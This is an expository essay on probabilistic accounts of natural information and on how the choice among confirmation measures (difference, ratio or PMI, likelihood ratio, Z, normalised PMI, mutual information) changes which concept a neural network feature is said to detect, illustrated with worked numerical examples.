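# How the choice of probability-raising measure changes what a signal or neural feature is said to be about

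## What it means for a signal to carry information by raising a probability

Natural information is the information that one event carries about another without any code or convention, as smoke carries information about fire, or tracks in the snow about a deer. Philosophers use the notion to explain perception, learning and animal communication. Many of them now define it in terms of probability, so that a signal carries information about whatever it makes more probable. Some researchers who study the internal workings of artificial neural networks reason in much the same way when they label part of a network a detector for dogs or for marriage. But the increase in probability can be measured as the difference between the new probability and the old, as their ratio, or as a ratio of likelihoods, and the choice of measure can change which of several things the signal appears most closely tied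 to.

E stands for the signal, the event whose content is in question, and H stands for a candidate content, a state of affairs the signal might be about.

### Dretske's demand for certainty

The philosopher Fred Dretske gave an influential definition in a 1981 book and restated it in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983). Under this definition, a signal carries the information that H just when H has probability 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but a probability below 1 given that knowledge alone. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel in the tank only if its reading leaves no chance that the tank is empty. Dretske also required a lawful connection between signal and content, so that a run of coincidences would not count.

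Dretske gave three reasons for requiring a probability of 1 rather than, say, 0.9. First, with a threshold of 0.9, a signal could give each of two conditions a probability of 0.91, and so carry the information that each holds, without carrying the information that both hold, because their joint probability might be below 0.9. Second, information could be lost along a chain, because C could carry the information that B, and B the information that A, without C carrying the information that A. Third, someone who pulls a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, and Dretske saw no reason to say that this person has the information that it is.

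Dretske thought that a signal has more than one content. A signal that carries the information that a figure is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle and a parallelogram. This is not much of a problem under the certainty requirement, because a signal that makes each of several things certain also makes their conjunction certain. That conjunction is the strongest content, and it implies all the others.

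Hardly any real signal satisfies Dretske's rule. Patrick Suppes, a philosopher of science, made this point in *Probability and information*, a commentary published alongside the précis. He took up the stock example of a Geiger counter whose click carries the information that an alpha ray was emitted. Physicists expect some false alarms and some misses from any particle counter, yet nobody would say that a counting experiment conveys no information. Only the false alarms break Dretske's rule, since a counter that misses some rays can still be right every time it clicks. Everyday signals also produce false alarms. *Information Without Truth* (Scarantino and Piccinini, 2010) gives the examples of spots that come from mumps instead of measles, smoke that comes from smoke machines, and doorbells rung by children who then run away.

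Suppes also answered the first two of Dretske's reasons. He replied that two probable things may be less probable together, as is ordinary in probability, and that in the real world we should expect information to decay as it passes along a chain. The argument from knowledge is harder to dismiss, and later probabilistic theorists mostly accept it. They no longer try to explain knowledge in terms of information, and aim more modestly to explain what organisms can learn from imperfect signals.

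### Changing a probability and leaving it high

In *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* (2015), Scarantino proposed replacing Dretske's definition with one that separates incremental information from overall support, which Dretske's definition does not distinguish. A signal carries incremental information about a state of affairs when it changes the probability of that state relative to some background data. The information is positive if the probability goes up and negative if it goes down. The signal's overall support for the state is the state's probability given the signal and the same background data. Background data are a set of propositions that nobody in particular has to know.

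Omitting the background data from the notation, we can write p(H) for the base rate of the content, which is its probability before considering the signal, and p(H|E) for its posterior, which is its probability given the signal. A signal carries incremental information about the content if the posterior differs from the base rate. Overall support is the posterior itself. Dretske required both a rise in probability and a posterior of 1.

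A signal can greatly raise the probability of something and still leave it improbable. Vervet monkeys, for example, give a distinctive alarm call for eagles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an eagle is near the troop in 100 of every 100,000 minutes, a base rate of 0.001. The monkeys call in 90 of those 100 minutes, but harmless birds also startle them into calling in 999 of the 99,900 minutes without an eagle. An eagle is therefore near in 90 of the 1,089 minutes with a call, so the posterior probability of an eagle given a call is about 0.083. The call makes an eagle more than eighty times as probable, but about eleven in twelve calls are false alarms.

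The monkeys call in 90% of the minutes when an eagle is near. This share, p(E|H) = 0.9, is the signal's firing rate for that content. If the troop moves to a place where eagles are near for one minute in ten, and the monkeys' habits don't change, the firing rate stays at 0.9 and the false alarm rate at 0.01. But because eagles are more common there, the posterior probability of an eagle given a call, p(H|E), rises to about 0.91, which makes the call a good reason to expect an eagle.

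Even if a receiver has to act on the posterior, experiments on conditioning suggest that the rise in probability matters a good deal. Stegmann's *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information* recounts work by the psychologist Robert Rescorla, who exposed rats to tones and electric shocks. When a shock came with probability 0.2 after a tone and never without one, the rats learned the association almost as strongly as they could. When the probability was 0.2 with or without the tone, they hardly learned it at all. The posterior was the same in both conditions, but the tone raised the probability of a shock only in the first.

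Rescorla compared the probability of a shock given the tone with its probability given no tone, and Scarantino and Piccinini's earlier definition uses the same comparison. Scarantino's later one compares the posterior with the base rate. The choice makes no difference to whether a signal counts as raising a probability. The base rate is a weighted average of the probabilities with and without the signal, so if the posterior exceeds one of the two figures it exceeds the other. By Bayes' theorem the verdict is also the same if one turns the question round and asks whether the signal occurs more often when the content holds than when it does not. (All this assumes that neither the signal nor the content is certain or impossible to begin with.)

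On this account, an eagle call carries information about eagles even when there is no eagle. Scarantino accepts this consequence, and distinguishes information about a state of affairs from information that the state of affairs obtains. A false alarm cannot carry the information that an eagle is present, but it still carries information about eagles because the call makes an eagle more probable than the background data alone do.

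### Content as a list

The account so far covers when a signal carries information about a given state, but not what the signal's content is. Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, addressed content using games in which a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal to a receiver, who acts on it. Skyrms measures the information in a signal by how far it shifts probabilities, and defines its content as a list of those shifts, with one entry for each possible state of the world. Each entry is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the state's posterior probability to its base rate. An entry of 1 means the signal has doubled the state's probability, and an entry of −1 means the signal has halved it.

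Scarantino applies the idea to an example of Dretske's, in which a source has four equally probable states and a signal makes one of them much more probable than the others.

| State | Base rate | Posterior | Entry in Skyrms's list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.25 | 0.07 | −1.84 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.68 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.07 | −1.84 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.06 | −2.06 |

Dretske thought the most one could say here was that the source is probably in state B. For Skyrms, the content is the whole last column. Content that can be stated in a "that" clause is then a special case, which arises when the signal rules out some states by reducing their probability to zero.

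Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, objected that an animal deciding whether to run needs to know how the world probably is. Once it knows that, it gains nothing by also learning how much the probabilities have changed, and if it learns only how much they have changed, it cannot tell what to do. In the table, state B goes from 0.25 to 0.80 and gets an entry of 1.68. A state that went from 0.0025 to 0.008 would get the same entry, though it would usually be foolish to treat the two alike. Godfrey-Smith also noticed that if posteriors replaced the changes, a signal that changed nothing would still have a content, since every state has some posterior. He concluded that there is probably no need to pick one of these lists as *the* content.

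Scarantino agrees and includes both. Under the amended definition, a signal's content consists of each state's name, the change in its probability (on Skyrms's logarithmic scale), and its posterior probability. In the table, this content is the state names and the last two columns. Scarantino insists on the names because two signals about entirely different matters could otherwise have identical lists of numbers, and so the same content.

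### Neural features as signals

An artificial neural network processes an input, such as a picture or a sentence, in a series of layers. Each layer represents the input as a long list of numbers, called activations. One can think of this list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A feature direction is a direction in that space that researchers treat as standing for a concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that one detects the concept by projecting the activations onto the direction, which gives a single number for how far the input lies along it. The simplest case is a single neuron, whose direction is one axis of the space.

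The hypothesis that networks represent concepts linearly does not hold everywhere. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report counterexamples, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. They also argue that such a claim is well defined only relative to a model, a location in it, a definition of the feature and a dataset. In one of their cases, a network trained on the moves of the board game Othello, the fit depended on which concept the researchers tried. Linear classifiers reading the network's activations were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate at telling whether a piece was black or white, but 99 per cent accurate at telling whether it was "mine" or "yours".

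A projection is a number, so to treat a feature as a signal that either occurs or does not, as an alarm call does, one has to choose a threshold and say that the feature fires when its activation exceeds it. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) sets the threshold at zero. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, describe a relative threshold, which counts a neuron as active for the inputs in some top percentile of its activations. Each choice defines a different event, and with a percentile rule the researcher also decides in advance how often the signal occurs.

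The probabilities come from inputs labelled with the concepts present in each. A concept's base rate is the share of all inputs that have its label. Its posterior is the same share, counted only among inputs on which the feature fires. The firing rate is how often the feature fires on inputs that have the label. Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, used this approach on a small language model they had trained on 37 novels by women of the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activations so that only a few units are active at once, and treated each unit as a possible feature. Their inputs were 665 short prompts labelled for eleven concepts; "His wife", for instance, is labelled marriage, female and male. They used an activation cut-off of 5.0 and kept only units that fired on 5 to 150 prompts.

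Mahran and Simbeck balanced the prompts across the eleven concepts, so the base rate of scandal in their data reflects their selection and may not match how often scandal comes up in the novels. Their choice of prompts sets the base rate for the feature, just as the number of eagles in an area sets it for the alarm call.

For each unit and concept, the researchers tested whether the unit's firing rate was higher on prompts with the concept than on prompts without it. This is the probability-raising test with the signal and the concept swapped. A unit can pass it for several concepts, so they also used a ranking measure called average precision to decide which concept was the unit's primary one.

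We also can't determine what a signal is about by conjoining everything it makes more probable, although on Dretske's account we could conjoin everything it makes certain. Suppose a signal indicates only that a fair die has landed on one or two. It raises the probability of "one or three" from a third to a half, and does the same for "two or three". The conjunction of the two is "three", which the signal rules out.

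In a toy example from Oikarinen and colleagues, a neuron is tested on six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and fires on the dogs and the cat. The firing doesn't raise the probability of "animal", which is already 1 because all six pictures show animals. It raises the probability of "dog" from one third to two thirds, "cat" from one sixth to one third, and "pet" from one half to 1. The neuron therefore carries positive information about all three, but the yes-or-no test of whether a probability rises can't determine which of them it detects. Under Dretske's rule the answer would be "pet", but only because this neuron makes no mistakes. Neurons ordinarily do make mistakes, and choosing one concept then requires comparing the sizes of the increases. Here all three probabilities double, so the increases are equal as ratios, but in percentage points "pet" gains the most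 and "cat" the least.

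## The measures defined and applied to one example

With only six pictures, ties like this one are common. A larger example, again with invented numbers, separates the measures fully. Suppose researchers run 1,000 labelled images through a network, and one feature fires on 100 of them. It fires on all 10 images of dalmatians, 80 of the 100 images of dogs (dalmatians included), 98 of the 300 images of animals (dogs included), and 2 of the 700 images that show no animal.

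| Content | Images | Of these, feature fires on | Base rate | Posterior | Firing rate | False alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dalmatian | 10 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 90/990 = 0.091 |
| Dog | 100 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 20/900 = 0.022 |
| Animal | 300 | 98 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.327 | 2/700 = 0.003 |

The false alarm rate, p(E|not-H), is how often the feature fires on images that lack the content. Whether a firing is a false alarm therefore depends on the content being considered. Firing on a poodle is a false alarm for "dalmatian" but a correct detection for "dog".

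### Difference, ratio and likelihood ratio

The difference measure, p(H|E) − p(H), is the posterior minus the base rate, and it can be read as a surplus. A random 100 of these images would contain about 10 dogs, but the 100 on which the feature fires contain 80, a surplus of 70. The surplus is 68 for animals and only 9 for dalmatians. The surplus for dalmatians could not be any higher, because the 100 firings could include at most ten of them. A content much rarer than the signal cannot score well on this measure, because it cannot gain many percentage points.

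The ratio measure is p(H|E) / p(H), the posterior divided by the base rate. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of this ratio, usually to base 2, which gives a value in bits. The logarithm increases with the ratio, so the two measures always rank contents in the same order. The entries in Skyrms's lists are PMIs, so ranking contents by those entries gives the same order as ranking them by the ratio.

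By Bayes' theorem, the ratio also equals p(E|H) / p(E), the firing rate for a given content divided by the feature's overall firing rate. For a single feature, the overall rate is the same for every content, here 0.1, so the ratio ranks contents by their firing rates. "Dalmatian" comes first because the feature fires on every dalmatian. The 90 of its 100 firings that are on something else don't affect this ranking.

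The likelihood-ratio measure is p(E|H) / p(E|not-H), the firing rate divided by the false alarm rate. It also equals the posterior odds divided by the prior odds. For dogs, the odds start at 1 to 9 and become 4 to 1 once the feature fires, a 36-fold increase. "Animal" gets the highest score, even though the feature doesn't fire on two thirds of the animals, because it almost never fires on images without an animal. That score depends on very few images. If the feature had fired on one of the 700 animal-free images instead of two, the ratio for "animal" would have been about 229, and if it had fired on none, the ratio would have been infinite.

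| Measure | Dalmatian | Dog | Animal | Highest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference | 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09 | 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 | 0.98 − 0.30 = 0.68 | Dog |
| Ratio | 0.10 ÷ 0.01 = 10 | 0.80 ÷ 0.10 = 8 | 0.98 ÷ 0.30 = 3.27 | Dalmatian |
| PMI (bits) | log₂ 10 = 3.32 | log₂ 8 = 3.00 | log₂ 3.27 = 1.71 | Dalmatian |
| Likelihood ratio | (10/10) ÷ (90/990) = 11 | (80/100) ÷ (20/900) = 36 | (98/300) ÷ (2/700) = 114 | Animal |

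So the same feature, with the same firing record, is most closely tied to dogs, dalmatians or animals, depending on the measure used. "Dog" only narrowly beats "animal" on the difference measure, but the winners on the other two measures are well ahead.

All three measures come from confirmation theory, the part of philosophy of science that studies how far evidence supports a hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats each as representing a family of measures that rise and fall together. Measures in the same family are ordinally equivalent, meaning that they give the same ranking in every case. The likelihood ratio, for example, can be rescaled to run from −1 to 1 by subtracting 1 from it and dividing the result by the ratio plus 1. Our three contents then score 0.83, 0.95 and 0.98. The order is the same, but the large gap between "dog" and "animal" has nearly vanished, so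 we can learn little from the size of such a gap alone.

One reason to use logarithms is that scores then add up. Suppose one signal raises a content's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, and another then raises it to 0.8. The ratios, 4 and 2, multiply to give the overall ratio of 8. The PMIs, 2 bits and 1 bit, add up to the overall 3 bits. According to the encyclopedia entry, if scores must always add up in this way, only one form in each family qualifies, apart from the choice of unit. These forms are the plain difference, the logarithm of the ratio and the logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

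### Carnap's measure, the likelihood difference and Z

*On Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support* (Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez, 2007) collects eight measures from the literature, no two of which are ordinally equivalent. They include the difference, versions of the ratio and the likelihood ratio, a measure proposed by Rudolf Carnap, and one by Robert Nozick.

Carnap's relevance measure is p(E and H) − p(E) × p(H). It compares how often the signal and the content occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated. It equals the difference measure multiplied by p(E), so for a single feature the two measures rank candidate contents in the same order. They can rank different features differently, because if two features raise the content's probability by the same amount, Carnap's measure gives a higher score to the one that fires more often.

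Nozick's measure, the likelihood difference, is p(E|H) − p(E|not-H). It subtracts the two probabilities that the likelihood ratio divides. In the example, the false alarm rates are all small, so subtracting them changes little and the ranking follows the firing rates. "Dalmatian" therefore ranks first. "Dog" ranks first on the other difference measure, which is a difference between two probabilities of the content rather than of the signal.

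| Measure | Dalmatian | Dog | Animal | Highest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carnap's relevance measure | 0.010 − 0.001 = 0.009 | 0.080 − 0.010 = 0.070 | 0.098 − 0.030 = 0.068 | Dog |
| Likelihood difference | 1.00 − 0.09 = 0.91 | 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.78 | 0.327 − 0.003 = 0.32 | Dalmatian |
| Z | 0.09 ÷ 0.99 = 0.09 | 0.70 ÷ 0.90 = 0.78 | 0.68 ÷ 0.70 = 0.97 | Animal |

The measure Z is Crupi and colleagues' own proposal. When a signal raises the probability of a content, Z is the increase divided by the largest increase possible:

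Z = [p(H|E) − p(H)] / [1 − p(H)]

When the signal lowers the probability, the divisor is p(H), so Z ranges from −1, when the signal rules the content out, to 1, when it makes the content certain. "Animal" ranks first on Z because its probability rose by 0.68 out of a possible 0.70.

Crupi and colleagues reached this formula by dividing each of their eight measures, except the likelihood ratio, by the most extreme value it could take for the content in question. All seven turned into the same measure. For dogs, the difference is 0.70 out of a possible 0.90, which is 0.78. Their version of the ratio subtracts 1, so that a signal that changes nothing scores zero. Dogs then score 7 out of a possible 9, which is also 0.78.

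The paper also gives an example in which its eight measures rank four pairs of signal and content in eight different ways. In one pair the signal raises the content's probability from 0.02 to 0.32, and in another from 0.70 to 0.98. The two pairs score almost the same on the difference measure, at 0.30 and 0.28. The rare content scores much higher on the ratio measure, at 16 against 1.4, but the common content scores higher on Z, at 0.93 against 0.31. Each pair has its own signal, which leaves more room for disagreement than when we ask what a single feature is about.

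### Rare contents and normalised PMI

PMI is the most widely used of these measures outside philosophy, largely because of its success in the statistical study of words. Church and Hanks (1990), in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, used it to find words that tend to occur together in large collections of text. They took the formula from the information theorist Robert Fano and estimated its probabilities by counting. In 44 million words of news reports, "set" occurred 13,046 times and "off" 20,693 times. If the two were unrelated, "off" would have closely followed "set" about 6 times, but it did so 463 times. The ratio is about 76, which gives a PMI of 6.2 bits.

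Church and Hanks found the scores unstable when counts were very small, so they ignored any pair that occurred together five times or fewer. The image example shows why such a rule is necessary. Suppose one of the ten dalmatian images shows a dalmatian in snow. The feature fires on it, so "dalmatian in snow" goes from a base rate of 0.001 to a posterior of 0.01. Its ratio is 10, the same as for "dalmatian", although it rests on one image instead of ten. No content can score higher than 10 for this feature, because no firing rate can exceed 1. Since the feature fires on a tenth of all images, even a feature unrelated to snow would have about one chance in ten of giving a one-image content this maximum score. Damani and Ghonge (2013), in *Appropriately Incorporating Statistical Significance in PMI*, point out that PMI depends only on relative probabilities and does not reflect the amount of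 evidence behind them.

Rare items can score well because they are specific to a topic, as well as because of small samples. Role and Nadif (2011), in *Handling the Impact of Low Frequency Events on Co-occurrence Based Measures*, ranked the words most strongly associated with "football" in Wikipedia titles and categories. PMI put "midfielder" first, followed by "midfielders" and "cornerbacks". A variant that cubes the joint probability inside the logarithm, and so gives more weight to frequent pairs, put "league" first, followed by "clubs" and "england". "Midfielder" is a reasonable result, since the word has little use outside football and similar sports. Role and Nadif say that the choice between specialised and general terms depends on the purpose.

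Normalised PMI is a milder correction, which Damani and Ghonge credit to the linguist Gerlof Bouma. It divides PMI by −log₂ p(E and H), which is the value PMI would have if the signal and the content occurred together just as often as they do now but never apart:

normalised PMI = log₂[p(H|E) / p(H)] / −log₂ p(E and H)

A signal and a content that only occur together score 1 on this measure, however rare they are, and unrelated ones score 0. In the example, "dalmatian" scores 3.32 ÷ 6.64 = 0.50, "dog" 3.00 ÷ 3.64 = 0.82 and "animal" 1.71 ÷ 3.35 = 0.51. "Dog" now scores highest because the feature and dogs come closest to occurring only together. The other two score lower because the feature fires on many things other than dalmatians and misses most animals.

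The correction often makes much less difference than it does here. When Role and Nadif ranked 70,922 pairs of words from the French Wikipedia, PMI and normalised PMI gave similar orders. For example, the words for "mushroom" and "basidiomycota" (a large division of fungi) had a PMI of 13.66 bits, while the words for "song" and "single" had 10.61. Their normalised scores were 0.92 and 0.91, so the mushroom pair still scored higher, even though the song pair was about nine times as common.

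### Average mutual information

The term "mutual information" by itself now usually refers to a different quantity. Church and Hanks, following Fano, used it for what others call PMI. In Claude Shannon's theory of communication it is an average, taken over everything that might happen at the source and the receiver. For a feature that either fires or does not, and a content that is either present or absent, there are four possible combinations. Average mutual information is the PMI of each combination, multiplied by the probability of that combination and added up:

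average mutual information = sum over the four combinations of p(x and y) × log₂[p(x and y) / (p(x) × p(y))]

Here x is "fires" or "does not fire", and y is "present" or "absent". For dogs, the images that show a dog and make the feature fire contribute 0.08 × 3.00 = 0.240 bits. The images that show a dog but do not make the feature fire are rarer than they would be by chance, so their PMI is negative, and they contribute 0.02 × −2.17 = −0.043 bits.

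| Combination | Dalmatian | Dog | Animal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fires, content present | 0.033 | 0.240 | 0.167 |
| Fires, content absent | −0.012 | −0.043 | −0.010 |
| Does not fire, content present | 0 | −0.043 | −0.085 |
| Does not fire, content absent | 0.013 | 0.105 | 0.103 |
| Average mutual information (bits) | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

The total is how much learning whether the feature fired reduces uncertainty about whether the content is present, averaged over all 1,000 images. "Dalmatian" scores low because only 1% of the images show one, which leaves only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty to remove. "Animal" starts with much more uncertainty, but the feature's failure to fire is a poor guide to whether an animal is present, because 202 of the 900 images on which it doesn't fire show one. "Dog" has the highest total, whereas PMI, which covers only the images in the top row, ranks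 "dalmatian" first.

Because this measure is an average, it does not show whether the signal makes the content more or less probable. If we replace "animal" with "no animal", the same four combinations are added in a different order, and the total is still 0.18 bits. Yet when the feature fires, the probability that there is no animal falls from 0.70 to 0.02. Someone who defines content by what a signal makes more probable would have to check the direction of the change separately.

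Dretske saw that an average over all signals could not measure the information in a single one, but as Scarantino points out, his replacement still contained an average. Dretske started with the surprisal of a state, which is −log₂ of its base rate, and subtracted the uncertainty that remains once the signal has arrived. That uncertainty is an average over all the possible states, so it is the same for every state. In the four-state example, where the signal raises state B from 0.25 to 0.80 and lowers the other three, each state has a surprisal of 2 bits and the remaining uncertainty is 1.04 bits. Dretske's formula therefore gives all four states 0.96 bits, including the three that the signal made less probable. Scarantino instead uses PMI, under the name "singular mutual information", and it is positive only for B.

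The choice between pointwise mutual information (PMI) and average mutual information also matters with real data. In *Collocation Extraction beyond the Independence Assumption*, Bouma (2010) tested how well each picks out fixed expressions from lists of word combinations. He scored them by average precision, which is high when the true cases come near the top of a ranking. One task was to find, in a list of 5,102 German combinations of a verb and a prepositional phrase, those in which the verb has little meaning of its own, as in the English "take into account". PMI scored 4.1%, hardly better than the 3.0% from a random order, while average mutual information scored 15.3%. On a list of German adjectives and nouns, judged by the strictest definition of a fixed expression, PMI did slightly better, with 45.6% against 42.3%.

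Bouma also notes that the likelihood-ratio test, a statistic often used for the same purpose, equals average mutual information multiplied by a constant. It therefore ranks our three contents in the order dog, animal, dalmatian, whereas the likelihood-ratio measure, despite the similar name, puts "animal" first.

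## The measure-sensitivity results in Bayesian confirmation theory

These measures come from Bayesian confirmation theory, where evidence supports a hypothesis when it raises the hypothesis's probability. Evidence corresponds to the signal and the hypothesis to the candidate content. The probabilities in this literature are usually someone's degrees of belief, whereas in the image example they are shares of a dataset. But the formulas are the same, so theorems about support also apply to signals.

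Confirmation theorists sometimes compare several pieces of evidence for one hypothesis, which is like asking which of several features is the best dog detector. They also compare several hypotheses given one piece of evidence, which is like asking what a single feature detects. A measure can cause problems in one of these comparisons but not the other.

### Seven arguments that depend on the measure

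Fitelson (1999), in *The Plurality of Bayesian Measures of Confirmation*, compared four measures: the difference, the logarithm of the ratio (which is PMI), the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and Carnap's relevance measure. All four meet the basic requirement that a confirmation measure be positive if the evidence raises the probability of the hypothesis, zero if it makes no difference, and negative if it lowers it.

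No two of the four measures are ordinally equivalent. A single case that two measures rank differently is enough to prove this for that pair. The image example provides such a case for every pair except the difference measure and Carnap's measure, which give different rankings only when there are two signals.

Fitelson then showed that seven well-known arguments in confirmation theory are valid on some of these measures and invalid on others. He called this the problem of measure sensitivity. Each argument is missing the premise that the measures on which it fails are the wrong ones to use.

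One of the seven is Paul Horwich's response to the paradox of the ravens. Sprenger (2020) explains in *The Paradoxes of Confirmation* that the paradox starts from the idea that instances support generalisations. A white shoe is an instance of "All non-black things are non-ravens", which is logically equivalent to "All ravens are black", so the shoe seems to support the claim about ravens. Bayesians usually accept this, but reply that a black raven supports the claim more because, on plausible assumptions, the claim is more probable given the raven than given the shoe. Brössel (2013) points out in *The Problem of Measure Sensitivity Redux* that this step requires Horwich to assume that whichever evidence gives a hypothesis the higher posterior probability also supports it more.

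This assumption holds for the difference, the ratio and the likelihood ratio because each rises with the posterior when the hypothesis's base rate is fixed. It fails for Carnap's measure. Suppose a second feature fires on only 5 of our 1,000 images, all of them dogs. It raises the probability of a dog to 1, while the original feature raises it only to 0.8. Carnap's measure gives the second feature 0.005 − 0.0005 = 0.0045 and the original one 0.070, because the original fires much more often. This difference in ranking affects which feature counts as the better dog detector, but not what either feature is about.

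### Irrelevant conjunction

Fitelson's paper also discusses the problem of irrelevant conjunction, which affects what a signal is about. In Sprenger's example, general relativity predicted that the sun would bend starlight, and astronomers observed this during the eclipse of 1919. If evidence supports any hypothesis that entails it, the observation also supports the hypothesis that general relativity is true and the moon is made of green cheese, because this conjunction entails the observation too.

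Bayesians get the same result. When H entails E, so does "H and X" for any X. E therefore raises the probability of H and of "H and X", as long as E was not initially certain and "H and X" was not initially impossible. But E need not raise the probability of X alone. To make the result less embarrassing, John Earman and others argued that E at least supports "H and X" less than it supports H.

If a hypothesis H entails the evidence E, then E confirms H more than it confirms the conjunction of H with a further claim X, according to the difference and likelihood-ratio measures but not the ratio measure. The ratio measure equals p(E|H) / p(E). Since H and H & X both entail E, the numerator is 1 for each, and both score 1 / p(E), whatever X is. This property of the ratio measure is called deductive insensitivity.

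In the same way, if a feature fires on every picture of a dog, then "dog" and "dog photographed on a Tuesday" have the same PMI. "Dalmatian" and "dalmatian in snow" tied earlier because the feature fires on every dalmatian. Adding more pictures of dalmatians in snow would make the score for "dalmatian in snow" more reliable but would not break the tie if the feature kept firing on all of them.

Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, showed that the tie does not require entailment. They call X an irrelevant conjunct when p(E|H and X) = p(E|H), meaning that adding X to H does not change the probability of the evidence. Fitelson's earlier definition also required X to be independent of H. Under the new definition, photographs of dogs could be more likely than photographs of other animals to come from Tuesday, and the day would still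 be irrelevant as long as the feature fired on the same share of Tuesday's dogs as of dogs in general.

Suppose 20 of our 100 dog images were taken on a Tuesday and the feature fires on 16 of them, the same 80% rate as for all 100.

| | Dog | Dog photographed on a Tuesday |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Posterior | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Difference | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Ratio | 8 | 8 |
| PMI (bits) | 3.00 | 3.00 |
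| Likelihood ratio | 36 | (16/20) ÷ (84/980) = 9.3 |
| Z | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Normalised PMI | 0.82 | 0.50 |

Hawthorne and Fitelson prove that the pattern in the first three measures is general. If E supports H, and X is an irrelevant conjunct that H does not make certain, then H scores higher than "H and X" on the difference and the likelihood ratio, and the two score the same on the ratio. Adding X multiplies both the base rate and the posterior by p(X|H), here one fifth, so their difference also shrinks to one fifth while their ratio stays the same. The likelihood ratio falls because the feature's 64 firings on dogs from other days now count as false alarms.

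The choice of measure affects how much support the extra conjunct removes even more than whether it removes any. The likelihood ratio falls to about a quarter of its value, from 36 to 9.3, but its rescaled version falls only from 0.95 to 0.81. Many confirmation theorists would treat these two as the same measure. Vassend (2017), in *Confirmation and the ordinal equivalence thesis*, argues that anyone who does so can no longer determine whether evidence favours one hypothesis over another substantially or only slightly.

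In real data, an irrelevant conjunct will seldom leave the firing rate exactly unchanged. If the feature had fired on 17 of Tuesday's 20 dogs instead of 16, the ratio for "dog photographed on a Tuesday" would have been 8.5, higher than the ratio for "dog". This could easily happen by luck, since a random sample of 20 from the 100 dog images has about a 39% chance of containing at least 17 on which the feature fires. A researcher who used PMI to choose among many such descriptions would almost certainly find an irrelevant one that scored higher than "dog". On the difference measure, the seventeenth firing would have raised the Tuesday description only from 0.14 to 0.15, still far below the 0.70 for "dog".

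*How to Confirm the Conjunction of Disconfirmed Hypotheses* (2009) shows that evidence can support a conjunction more than it supports either part, under the same conditions for ten different measures. Evidence can even support a conjunction while lowering the probability of both parts. For example, a set of 100 animal pictures might contain 10 black dogs, 40 dogs of other colours, 40 black animals that are not dogs, and 10 animals that are neither black nor dogs. Suppose a feature fires on four of the black dogs and six of the animals that are neither. Its firing lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.5 to 0.4, and does the same for "black", but raises the probability of "black dog" from 0.1 to 0.4. Every probability-raising measure therefore gives "black dog" a positive score and gives "dog" and "black" negative scores.

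### Whether the tie is a fault

Fitelson also compares two cases that involve no conjunctions. In the first, evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis from 0.09 to 0.9. In the second, it raises the probability from 0.00009 to 0.0009. The ratio of posterior to prior probability is 10 in both cases, but the difference is 0.81 in the first and 0.00081 in the second. The likelihood ratio, which equals the posterior odds divided by the prior odds, is 91 in the first case and about 10 in the second.

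Fitelson argues that rejecting the ratio measure because the evidence seems to do more for the hypothesis that ends up at 0.9 begs the question. A defender of the ratio measure thinks that the two increases are equal. The intuition may also be a response to the posterior of 0.9 rather than to the increase, a confusion that Hawthorne and Fitelson warn against.

The tie is more troubling when both hypotheses are candidates for what one feature represents. Suppose a feature fires on 10,000 of 100,000 images, including all 9,000 that show dogs and all 9 that show otters. This gives Fitelson's probabilities, with "dog" rising from 0.09 to 0.9 and "otter" from 0.00009 to 0.0009. Both have a PMI of 3.32 bits, but the label "otter" would be wrong for 9,991 of the 10,000 firings. This is a good reason not to choose labels by PMI alone. It is a weaker objection to using PMI to measure how far each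 probability has moved, as Skyrms does.

The same tie is a problem for the usual Bayesian answer to Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue". An object is grue if it is green and has already been observed, or blue and has not yet been observed. "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" both entail that the emeralds observed so far are green, so this observation supports both. Sprenger explains that Bayesians accept this but hold that the observation supports the green hypothesis more because that hypothesis was more plausible to start with. Suppose the green and grue hypotheses have priors of 0.3 and 0.001, and the observation had a probability of 0.5. The posteriors are then 0.6 and 0.002. The green hypothesis scores higher on the difference measure (0.3 against 0.001) and the likelihood ratio (3.5 against 2.0), but both hypotheses score 2 on the ratio measure.

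*Irrelevant Conjunction and the Ratio Measure or Historical Skepticism* (Pitts 2011) defends the ratio measure's equal support for H and "H and X". Pitts argues that adding an irrelevant X should ideally make no difference to the degree of support. On other measures, the support for "H and X" depends strongly on how much one believes X, which may be a matter of opinion. Pitts also argues that historians who use present evidence to support a claim about the past rely on an irrelevant conjunct, that the past really was as it now appears, so if irrelevant conjunctions got no support, historical claims would get none either.

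Maher (2004), in *Bayesianism and Irrelevant Conjunction*, objects to the strategy of showing that the conjunction gets less support, because it does not work on every measure and, where it does, it only softens the conflict with intuition. Maher thinks it better to show that the intuition is wrong. Even so, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a near-consensus against the ratio measure as a measure of support, and omits it when presenting results that hold for the difference, the likelihood ratio and Z.

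### Irrelevant conjuncts when the probability falls

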